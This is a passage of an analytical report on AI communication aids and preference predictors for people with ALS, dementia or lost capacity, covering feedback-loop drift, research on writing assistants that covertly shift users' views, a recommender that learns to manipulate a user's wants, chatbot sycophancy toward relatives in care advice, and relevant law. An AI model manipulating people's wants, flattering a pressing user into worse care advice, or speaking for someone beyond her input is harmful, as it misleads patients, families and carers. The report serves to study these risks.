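Spencer, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative incidence of motor and cognitive features*, cite earlier estimates that about 9–15% of people with ALS eventually develop FTD. Of the 168 people in their own records whose illness began as ALS, 16 (10%) later showed some change in thinking or behaviour, on average 20 months after their first symptoms. These changes were much more common in carriers of a mutation in the gene C9orf72 (12 of 65, or 18%) than in the other patients (4 of 103, or 4%). Carriers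 were overrepresented in the sample, so 10% may be too high for ALS in general, although a search of old medical records could also miss mild changes.

Other patients already have cognitive problems at diagnosis. *Repeated cognitive assessments show stable function over time in patients with ALS* found cognitive impairment in 38% of 216 newly diagnosed patients, including 8% who met the criteria for FTD. Its title suggests that a decline like Helen's is unusual. *ALS-specific cognitive and behavior changes associated with advancing disease stage in ALS* found more impairment at later stages among 161 patients, but it compared different people at each stage instead of following the same people over time. Helen therefore represents perhaps one user in ten.

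Helen's aid would hide many of the early signs. The changes that Spencer and colleagues looked for include apathy, disinhibition and lack of insight. The aid masks disinhibition when it offers a milder version of something cruel she has typed, and apathy when it suggests a question about the grandchildren because she has nothing to say. *Beyond Motor Decline in ALS* lists loss of insight among the diagnostic criteria for FTD in people with ALS, and someone who has lost insight is unlikely to report that her aid no longer speaks for her. The aid could also supply the explanation when a doctor assessing her capacity asks her to describe her treatment in her own words.

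Users can make fewer corrections for reasons other than dementia. *Non-motor symptoms in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports apathy in up to 60% of people with ALS, so some users may stop correcting their aids because they no longer care enough to. Others may stop because the aid has improved.

### A feedback loop in numbers

A simple model illustrates how a small bias can build up once the aid learns from its own output, though no real aid works exactly like this.

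Let u be the number of visitors Helen wants each week, and m the aid's current estimate of that number. The aid also has a bias, b, towards accepting visits, perhaps because friendly replies are common in the text its language model learned from. Helen's present signal determines a share c of each message, and the aid's biased estimate determines the rest:

message = c × u + (1 − c) × (m + b)

After each message, the aid moves its estimate towards what it has just said, as if all of it had come from Helen. The estimate stops moving when it equals the message. Replacing m with the message and rearranging gives the lasting error:

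message − u = b(1 − c)/c

If Helen wants two visitors a week and the bias is half a visitor, the results are:

| Helen's share, c | Lasting error | Visitors requested | Error if the aid learns only from messages she spells out herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11b | 2.06 | 0.1b |
| 0.5 | b | 2.5 | 0.5b |
| 0.1 | 9b | 6.5 | 0.9b |

When Helen supplies most of each message, her input keeps correcting the estimate and the bias has little effect. When she supplies a tenth, the same bias more than triples the number of visitors. If she supplies nothing, the error keeps growing.

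The drift is also gradual. Suppose the estimate starts out correct, Helen's share is 0.1, and the aid adopts each message as its new estimate. The error is 0.9b after one message, 1.7b after two and 5.9b after ten. Mark would probably see no sudden change, because each message closely resembles the one before.

A real bias might not stay constant. If it pulls towards what most people say, the drift stops once Helen sounds like most people. The model also assumes that her own signal is accurate, which becomes less likely as her language deteriorates.

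The last column shows a partial remedy. If the aid updates its estimate only on messages Helen spells out letter by letter, the estimate settles at what she wants, and the only error left is the bias in the current message. At a share of 0.1, the error is a tenth as large. But she spells out fewer messages as her dementia advances, so the estimate would depend more and more on old ones.

### When acceptance stops being informative

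The aid learns only from sentences Helen accepts, so her approval can break this loop only while she rejects the bad ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 suggestions fit what she wants to say. In the first year she accepts 76 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20. Once she has dementia, she still accepts 76 of the 80 but also accepts 19 of the other 20, so a fifth of the accepted sentences are wrong, the same share as among the suggestions.

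Her approval no longer screens the aid's suggestions, so the aid is training on its own output. The acceptance rate has risen from 78% to 95%, which the manufacturer could easily mistake for an improvement.

Even healthy people often accept a model's draft of their opinions without correcting it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political questions. A language model then drafted a paragraph for each person, who had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the drafts, mostly lightly, and preferred the model's version to their own in 63% of cases.

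About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted versions made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and slightly less angry. Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. But when the researchers warned a new group of writers that this could happen, the new group edited no more than the first group had.

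The distortion was larger when the writer contributed less. Across 20 measures, it averaged 10.5 points when the model received only a number for how strongly the person agreed, and 4.8 when it rewrote a complete paragraph. It was also larger for people whose own writing was weaker. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own words gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. If the same pattern holds for communication aids, the aid will hide more of Helen's decline as it gets worse. That is a guess, because the study tested members of the public writing about politics.

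Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the distortion by having their software generate several drafts and choose the one least likely to exaggerate the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers then preferred the AI's version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. An aid that learned from which drafts its users accepted would therefore tend to learn to exaggerate again.

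### How a system can change the wants it serves

In the visitor model, Helen's wish stays the same and the aid's estimate drifts away from it. An aid could also change the wish. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when designers ignore this possibility. Standard training methods assume that a person's reward function stays fixed. In the paper's model, it depends on her state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can alter.

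In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third item. Training favours whatever produces the highest total, so the system can learn to manipulate Bob without being instructed to.

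Something similar could happen to Helen without any conspiracy theories. She used to enjoy arguing with Mark about politics, but she rejects many of the aid's suggestions during an argument. If the designers train the aid to maximise the number of suggestions she accepts, it will offer more agreeable replies. Mark finds less to argue with and drops the subject, and after some months Helen no longer misses it. If surveyed, she would truthfully say she was satisfied.

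Serving the wants she had at the start doesn't solve the problem. It can cause what Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in", in which the system holds a person to her old preferences even after she has good reason to change them. It can also make her unhappy with the result. They adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life. They compare eight possible objectives:

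| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction of her wants at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as she judges it at the end | Ignores her earlier objections to being changed |
| Satisfaction of her initial wants | Can lock them in, or leave her miserable |
| Satisfaction of the wants she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her develop better ones, and may still influence her |
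| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her wants would have developed | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Some influence takes only one step, and the system is less useful |
| Satisfaction of one "correct" set of wants | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Results at least as good as inaction, by every set of wants she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

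Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their examples are small and invented, so they don't show that any existing aid has changed its user's wants. The choice between initial and current wants resembles the dispute over Margo, except that an aid can influence what its user comes to want.

Dementia makes the fourth and fifth objectives especially hard to apply, since both depend on how Helen's wants would have developed without the aid. Even without it, her illness and years of near silence would have changed what she wanted, and it is hard to see why we should judge the aid's effects against either change.

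### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

There is experimental evidence that writing assistants can change what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour one side.

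People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those who wrote alone. Many also shifted their opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shifts were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. People who finished quickly followed it more closely, which may mean that a hurried or tired user is easier to influence.

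*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions.

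The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four other topics, including the death penalty. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and warning people about the bias did not help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the researchers' summary, also reports that the assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text.

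So Helen could reject all the suggestions and still be influenced by them, and her acceptance log would not show it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. People using an opinionated assistant moved from searching their memories for ideas to evaluating and building on the ideas it showed them.

In these experiments, researchers measured effects soon after a single session with assistants they had deliberately made one-sided. Most commercial models are less slanted, and the effect may fade within days. But Helen uses her aid for every conversation, and nobody knows whether the effect builds up over years.

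### When a relative does the typing

As Helen types less, Mark starts asking a chatbot about her care. He describes her condition and says what he would prefer, so most of the chatbot's input now comes from him.

Language models tend to agree with whoever is using them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied its effects when the user is not the patient. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidance about older people, children and animals. One language model played a relative or owner, while others gave advice as the doctor or vet. The relative or owner asked neutral questions in some conversations and kept requesting a worse option in others.

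The researchers looked at cases where a model had first answered a neutral question appropriately. Over five exchanges, a request for the worse option raised the rate of bad advice by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol gave bad advice in 3.9% of neutral conversations and 33.9% of those with such a request. When the relative also stressed that good care was hard to manage, which many exhausted families could truthfully say, the figure was 65.2%.

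In 112 cases about older people, the researchers compared a relative's request with the same request from the patient. Bad advice increased by 33.4 points when the relative asked and 35.4 when the patient did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An obvious check on a relative's request is to ask what the patient wants, but models did this, or recommended it, in only 12.6% of the answers where their advice first went wrong and 17.5% of the final answers where it had stayed appropriate.

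The size of the effect is uncertain, because another language model judged the advice. Two medical trainees who reviewed a sample also found more bad advice under pressure, but they recorded increases of 17 and 20 points, compared with 47 from the automatic judge. The simulated relatives were also unusually persistent. In the children's cases, an instruction to put the patient's care first reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

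Models may respond much less to a patient's values when these appear only in a case description. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two medical cases and added statements of the patient's values, such as preferring quality of life to length of life. The models wrote every time that they had taken these values into account, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was. Without any stated values, the most and least aggressive models were 1.5 points apart, so the choice of model could matter more than what the patient had said.

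This was a small pilot. Each model answered each version once and rated its own recommendation. No doctor judged how much the answers should have changed, and in some cases they shouldn't change, because one treatment is best whatever the patient values.

The two studies seem to conflict, since one found models too easily swayed by preferences and the other found them rather unresponsive. They used different models and cases, but the way the preference reached the model may also explain the difference. In Mishra and colleagues' study, relatives repeated their requests over several exchanges, while in Basu's, a patient's preference was one sentence in a case description. Helen is in a similar position to Basu's patients, because her wishes are a line in what Mark typed, while Mark can keep arguing as the relatives did.

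### Trust in a familiar voice

When Mark hears his mother's voice on the phone, he assumes she is there and thinking clearly. This is usually reasonable with natural speech, because the same person produces the voice and the words. But a cloned voice can speak words Helen did not compose. It also lacks the pauses, slurring and searching for words that might have shown him something was wrong, and it sounds equally confident whether Helen spelled out the sentence or glanced at a button.

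Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance can earn people extra trust even in writing. They gave 802 readers 20 pence each and let them send some of it to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and could return a share. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. The difference was 2.49 pence when the AI had greatly changed the impression a writer made, and 0.58 pence when it had changed it little. The extra trust was therefore greatest where the text represented the writer least. The study can't show how much a familiar voice would add, but a son would probably trust his mother's voice at least as much as a stranger's paragraph.

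When people trust a voice, others also have a reason to control it. Mark could write Helen's profile, deleting the messages in which she criticised him and keeping the affectionate ones. He might do this from kindness, believing her sharper remarks came from the illness. A care company could supply an aid that tends to suggest "I'm fine, thank you", which would save its staff time. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* warns that the operators of such systems might sell their influence to commercial or political groups. In the visitor model, any of these people would be setting b, and their influence would grow as Helen's share of the message fell.

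Carers may also stop looking at Helen and asking her questions, because the aid always has an answer. If she frowns while it says that she is comfortable, a busy nurse may believe the aid. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives some reason to expect this. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answers in about 33% of the trials where it disagreed with them and 0.3% of the trials where it agreed. A nurse who knows Helen well might be less easily swayed than participants looking at strangers' faces, but a new nurse might not be.

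Helen's carers could communicate with her for a few minutes each day with the suggestions turned off, and keep what she types. They could also repeat a simple authorship test every month. A steady fall in what she can convey without suggestions would show a decline that her fluent messages hide.

### The cost of withholding help

Turning the suggestions off permanently would also harm Helen. At two words a minute, she would need an hour to write a 120-word explanation of why she wants to stay at home. She would probably give up and type "home", and other people would decide what she meant, as they did with the Dublin patient with aphasia who ended up in the hospital chapel.

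Human carers also misjudge what people want, as relatives often do when they predict a patient's treatment choices. Carers can create feedback loops too. A nurse who decides that Helen likes the radio may switch it on every morning and take her silence as confirmation. If the aid can still convey even a tenth of what Helen means, it may at least let her ask for the radio to be turned off.

A general ban on suggestions for people with ALS would be hard to defend, because about nine in ten of them will never develop FTD. Removing suggestions only after a dementia diagnosis is more targeted, but the diagnosis doesn't show that Helen has stopped contributing to her messages. Removing them would also take away her quickest way of communicating when she is least able to manage with a slower one.

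Whether the aid does more harm than good depends on two kinds of error. A missed wish is one that Helen had and nobody learned about. A false wish is one that other people acted on although she didn't have it. The aid reduces the first and may increase the second, so it does less harm overall if

missed wishes prevented × harm of each > false wishes added × harm of each

A trial could estimate these numbers. Researchers would recruit people with ALS, some of them with early FTD. Each person would spend several weeks with the full aid, several with a version that speaks only what they spell out, and several with no device, relying on carers to interpret them. A random order would keep the progress of the disease from favouring one method.

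The researchers would need to know what each person wanted. For simple wishes, they could let the person choose between two real objects by looking at one, with the aid off and her carers out of the room, and then see whether her carers learned of her choice. For other wishes, they could check how she responded to what she was given. They would have to repeat the trial as the dementia progressed, because an aid that helps in the first year might mislead people in the third.

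Suppose the spelling-only version of Helen's aid misses 60 wishes a week and leads carers to act on 5 false ones, while the full aid misses 20 and leads them to act on 15. The full aid prevents 40 missed wishes but leads carers to act on 10 more false ones, so it is better unless acting on a false wish is more than four times as harmful as missing a real one. That is unlikely for a cup of tea, but quite possible for the sale of her house. The aid could therefore complete Helen's sentences about tea and require her to spell out anything about the house.

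## What standing could a machine's account of someone's wishes have in law and care?

Suppose Helen's aid says, in her voice, that she agrees to sell her house. Her solicitor has to find out whether she composed the sentence and whether she has the capacity to decide. If she lacks capacity, the sentence can't authorise the sale, but it may still be evidence of what she wants. How much that evidence counts depends on the law where she lives.

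### Best interests in England and Wales

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, everyone must assume that Helen has capacity until someone shows that she probably lacks it for this decision. She has it if she can understand the relevant information, retain it at least briefly, weigh it, and communicate her decision by any means. Before concluding that she can't decide, the people around her must take all practicable steps to help her. That would probably include turning off the suggestions and giving her an afternoon to spell out her answer.

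If she still can't decide, someone else must decide in her best interests. According to the official notes to the Act, it leaves "best interests" undefined because it covers such a wide range of decisions. Instead, decision-makers must consider several things, as far as they can reasonably find them out:

- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity
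- the beliefs and values that would probably influence her decision if she had capacity
- anything else she would probably consider.

A decoder could supply evidence of her present feelings, and a personalised predictor (P4) could estimate how her values would affect her decision. But she did not write the statement that a P4 composes in her style, which is another reason to show the family her own original emails.

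The Act doesn't rank these considerations, so a doctor could accept that a prediction is accurate and still decide against it. A family might one day argue that a doctor who ignored a cheap, reliable predictor had failed to find out something she reasonably could have. Current predictors aren't accurate enough to give that argument much support.

An advance decision to refuse treatment is much stronger. If it is valid and applies to the situation, it has the same effect as a refusal from a patient with capacity. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, the patient must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. Someone else can sign for her, but only in her presence and at her direction. Even an accurate prediction of her wishes cannot meet these conditions.

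A prediction could still weaken an advance decision, because the refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe the patient failed to anticipate something that would have changed her mind. Suppose Margo had never imagined being happy with dementia. Her family could use a model trained on her letters to argue she would have decided differently had she known. A court would need to be careful with this argument, because it could let a statistical guess override a decision she actually made.

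### Clear and convincing evidence in the United States

American courts sometimes demand stronger evidence of what the patient herself wanted. In *Cruzan* (1990), Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state after a car crash, and her parents wanted doctors to stop feeding her through a tube. A former housemate recalled her saying that she wouldn't want to live unless she could be at least halfway normal. The US Supreme Court held that Missouri could require "clear and convincing" evidence of her wishes, a standard stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than "beyond reasonable doubt".

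In *Wendland* (2001), California's Supreme Court applied the same standard to a man who was conscious but had severe brain damage. His wife, also his court-appointed conservator, wanted to stop his tube feeding. He had told relatives that he wouldn't want to live like a vegetable, but the judges thought his remarks did not clearly cover the condition he was in. The ruling concerned conscious patients who had not left formal instructions or chosen someone to decide for them. Most American families make such decisions without going to court.

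A prediction from a tool that is right 70% of the time would not be clear and convincing evidence. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough if the tool used only population data, because the judges in *Wendland* wanted evidence of what this man had said about this condition. If a P4 relied on a remark he had made, the judges could assess the remark themselves.

The strict standard also favours continuing treatment. Courts don't express it as a number, but if it required a 75% chance that the patient would refuse, doctors would continue treatment whenever there was more than a 25% chance that she wanted it. By the earlier formula, this makes sense if wrongly withdrawing treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, and not every patient would agree that it is.

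### The dispute over Article 12

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the ability to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a contract. It differs from decision-making capacity, which is a set of mental abilities.

In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors and interprets the treaty, argues that states may not take away someone's legal capacity because she makes decisions poorly. It also rejects testing whether she can understand and weigh information, partly because such a test "presumes to be able to accurately assess the inner-workings of the human mind". The Committee says states must replace substitute decision-making with support, not just offer support alongside it. If nobody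 can determine what a person wants after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of her best interests.

The Committee counts a system as substitute decision-making if it removes a person's legal capacity, even for one decision; lets someone else appoint the decision-maker, possibly against her will; or bases decisions on her objective best interests. The original text joined these criteria with "and", which required all three, but the Committee later corrected it to "or". If a woman chose a P4 herself to follow only her wishes, the original definition would not have covered the arrangement. The corrected one does if the P4 takes over because she has lost the legal power to decide.

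Governments have interpreted Article 12 very differently, and the Committee's interpretation is influential but not binding. When they ratified the Convention, Canada and Australia declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. Supporters of that position can argue that when a patient is unconscious, someone else has to decide whether she goes on a breathing machine, and the decision isn't hers even if it is called an interpretation of her will. The Committee's defenders can reply that, under its interpretation, the decision-maker has to try to work out what she wants and can no longer overrule her for her own good.

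The disagreement matters more for someone like Ruth, who usually says she is staying in her house, while a model estimates an 80% chance that she wants to live in the care home. If she lacks capacity for this decision, English law would let others weigh what she says against the model's estimate, her loneliness and her old wish for privacy. They might move her after considering whether a less restrictive option would work. In the Committee's view, an estimate based on her smiles could not override what she says. Her son could treat it as a reason to arrange another visit or ask her again. He should also look for company and evening help that would let her stay.

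The legal scholar Paul Skowron argues that people should not confuse the "best" interpretation of someone's wishes with the "true" one, as engineers might. This matters especially for people like the man who wanted the garden room only when his daughter asked with a smile, since he may have no definite wish for a model to infer correctly.

### Evidence, advice and decisions

The same prediction about the man with pneumonia can have different standing. If it is evidence, his doctor or a judge considers it along with the other evidence, and others can challenge it. If it is advice, his daughter is free to reject it. If it is a decision, it determines whether he goes to hospital.

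It is easy to count a model's prediction twice when a relative has relied on it. Suppose that, before anyone gives a view, a man is as likely to want hospital care as to refuse it. His daughter and the model are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both predict that he would refuse, the probability that he would is about 84% (odds of 49 to 9). If she read the model's prediction first and adopted it, her agreement adds nothing and the probability is still 70%. A judge who heard only her conclusion couldn't tell whether she had reached it independently.

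A model's advice can become a decision when nobody objects. Under Rid and Wendler's weak default, if an exhausted daughter said nothing, the model's answer would take effect even though no person had chosen it.

No jurisdiction appears to let software act as a health-care proxy. In England and Wales, only an individual aged 18 or over can make health decisions for someone under a power of attorney or as a court-appointed deputy. A trust corporation, a company authorised to manage other people's property, can manage a person's money but cannot make decisions about their treatment. Even a human deputy may not refuse life-sustaining treatment on the person's behalf.

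Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to let an algorithm decide for patients who have no legal surrogate, which would therefore need a change in the law. These patients have the most to gain, because nobody who knows them can speak for them, but this also means that nobody would notice if the algorithm was wrong about them.

The legal research is still at an early stage. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) found 16 publications with arguments about AI predictors, half of them commentaries. The publications contained more arguments against the predictors than for them, though a count doesn't show which are stronger. One objection is that predictors could give clinicians more power at the expense of relatives. Refolo and colleagues left the legal analysis to a later study.

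In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% said they would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide. Among 26 people who had acted as surrogates, 21 supported the idea. Neither result shows support for letting the predictor decide. One concern among the surrogates was that hospitals might use predictions to limit expensive treatment.

### Consent and testimony through a device

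A brain-computer interface raises a different legal problem because its user may have full capacity. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* (Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues, 2022) examines whether courts and doctors could rely on speech decoded from the brain.

In *Byndom v. State* (2001), an American case, a woman with cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities testified against a man accused of sexually assaulting her. She used a speech device containing phrases that a rehabilitation worker had helped prepare by asking her yes-or-no questions. The defence argued that these phrases were hearsay, meaning a report of what someone had said outside court. The trial judge excluded the prepared phrases but allowed her yes-or-no answers, and the jury convicted the man. The appeal judges upheld the conviction and held that her use of the device was not hearsay, because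 she was in court and could answer questions directly with the words she wanted.

That reasoning might not extend to a device that uses a language model. A lawyer could test the woman's prepared phrases by asking a question the rehabilitation worker had not expected. A language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, so cross-examination would be a weaker check unless the court knew what she had contributed to the answer.

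Chandler and colleagues leave open whether consent through decoded speech would be legally effective. In Canada, a patient must personally consent to an assisted death or to donating a kidney while alive, so a doctor who relied on invalid consent could be committing a crime. The law often protects someone who reasonably but mistakenly believed there was consent, though usually only if they took reasonable steps to check. Nobody has settled what those steps would be for a brain-computer interface. A doctor could start with a message-passing test, then ask about the decision in several ways, including with "yes" and "no" reversed.

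Rejecting decoded speech altogether would also be dangerous. Chandler and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of 40 people who used communication aids reported experiencing crime or abuse. If courts refused to hear them, the people who harmed them would be less likely to be held to account. A court that doubts the device also should not conclude that its user lacks capacity.

### What people might delegate

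Sim and colleagues had their 15 participants in Singapore train an AI agent, then asked what role they would give one. Thirteen had a close relative or friend with a life-limiting illness, and six could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

Participants disagreed about how much to delegate. Some wanted help working out their values or rehearsing hard decisions. Others wanted the agent to defend their wishes against relatives. One man recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor something else. A woman said she would trust the agent more than a doctor, who she believed would be legally required to attempt resuscitation. Several participants wanted a person to have the final say. One man thought the decision about life support was too painful to leave to the agent, although he had agreed with the agent in four of the five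 scenarios.

Another participant chose resuscitation in most scenarios, even though she thought it rarely worked, because she wanted her children to know that someone had tried. A model that recorded only her choices might infer that she wanted to live as long as possible, and then mispredict her other treatment choices.

Participants wanted to record their wishes while their minds were clear, but were less sure when the agent should stop learning. One woman liked the idea of a "buddy" that changed with her as she aged, but worried about continual learning and still preferred fixed documents. The researchers, more than the participants, argued for explicit cut-offs. They want designers to state when an agent starts and stops acting, what information can change its decisions and who may supply it.

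Sim and colleagues think the most feasible role over the next five to ten years is an advocate that presents a person's wishes without having the final say. In Singapore, doctors don't have to follow even a human proxy's instructions about resuscitation. The study's participants were capable adults imagining a future illness, so it can't show how such an agent would work for someone who had already lost capacity.

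### Safeguards and the failures they address

Researchers have proposed safeguards against most ways a machine could misrepresent someone, but have tested few of them on people with impaired capacity.

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A model speaks for someone without her permission | Advance permission naming the data and uses | Surveys of support for predictors in general |
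| Listeners take the machine's words for hers | Labels showing what she produced | No known test |
| The software guesses when her signal is weak | Abstention, or a lock that she controls | Small BCI studies of people who think clearly |
| The aid carries on unchanged as she declines | Review when her capacity changes | No known test |
| Nobody answers for a mistake | A person responsible for the decision | Indirect, and not reassuring |
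| The provider serves its own interests | Fiduciary duties | A proposed design |

English law may already allow a form of advance permission. Someone who grants a power of attorney can attach conditions, so Helen could have appointed Mark on condition that he consult a model trained on her letters. She could also have specified which letters he may use, which decisions he may consult the model on and who may see the results. But she could not have made its predictions binding, because Mark would still have to act in her best interests.

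It is less clear how Helen could withdraw her permission. In England, she can revoke a power of attorney only while she has capacity, but the Committee thinks a person must be able to refuse or end support at any time. If she pushed the screen away after developing dementia, Mark would have good reason to stop using the model, even if her earlier permission was still legally valid.

Labels could show the letters she typed in one colour and the software's additions in another, but a simple word count would be misleading. If she types only "not" in "I do not want to go home", she has supplied one word in seven but determined what the sentence means. A court would learn more from a log of her signals and the rejected suggestions, but the log could also be used against her. Chandler and colleagues describe an Ohio man whom police charged with arson after obtaining the data from his pacemaker.

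The software should decide whether to abstain based on how strongly the woman's signal favours one message over the others. In the earlier example of "bills" and "pills", the language model gave "pills" a 90% probability before any signal arrived, so a rule that let the software speak whenever it was 85% confident would print "pills" even if she had contributed nothing. The rule should also leave her some way to communicate, since an aid that abstains whenever she is tired could silence her for most of the day.

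Chandler and colleagues also suggest an on-off switch, approval before sending and a signal for errors. Like Kunz's keyword lock and Harrell's checks on his own sentences, these controls protect people who notice mistakes, but they would do much less for Helen, who accepts almost everything.

For Helen, it would be safer to let the results of a monthly authorship test trigger a review than to wait for Mark to become concerned. The review should also consider whether she might recover. English decision-makers must ask whether a person is likely to regain capacity and, if so, when. A patient confused by an infection may be able to answer for herself in two days, so if the decision can wait, nobody needs to predict her wishes.

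Making a human responsible offers little protection if the human in charge just approves what the machine recommends, and some participants in Singapore gave up their own answers for the agent's. A surrogate should therefore write down her own view and her reasons before seeing the prediction. The Committee would also let third parties challenge a supporter who isn't following the person's wishes, which would help when the supporter chose or trained the model.

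Doctors and lawyers have fiduciary duties, which require them to put their patients' or clients' interests ahead of their own. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes building such duties into AI models that interpret brain signals, with a separate "guardian model" to enforce them. In a commentary for CAFE, a participant in UNESCO's negotiations on neurotechnology argues that these models should serve the person whose brain they read, rather than shareholders or advertisers. Such a duty would forbid a supplier from steering Helen towards "I'm fine, thank you" to save a care company money.

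The duty would be harder to apply when Helen's wishes and interests conflict. Lawyers generally follow their clients' instructions, while doctors may refuse to give treatment they think is harmful. A guardian model would need a rule for choosing between these approaches. If it had to infer Helen's wishes before protecting them, it could make the same mistakes as the aid it was supervising.

Rules on neural data offer only partial protection. UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. California gives extra privacy protection to data from measurements of the nervous system, but its definition of neural data excludes information inferred from non-neural sources. A want that software infers from Ruth's brain activity might therefore count as neural data, but the same want inferred from her smile would not.
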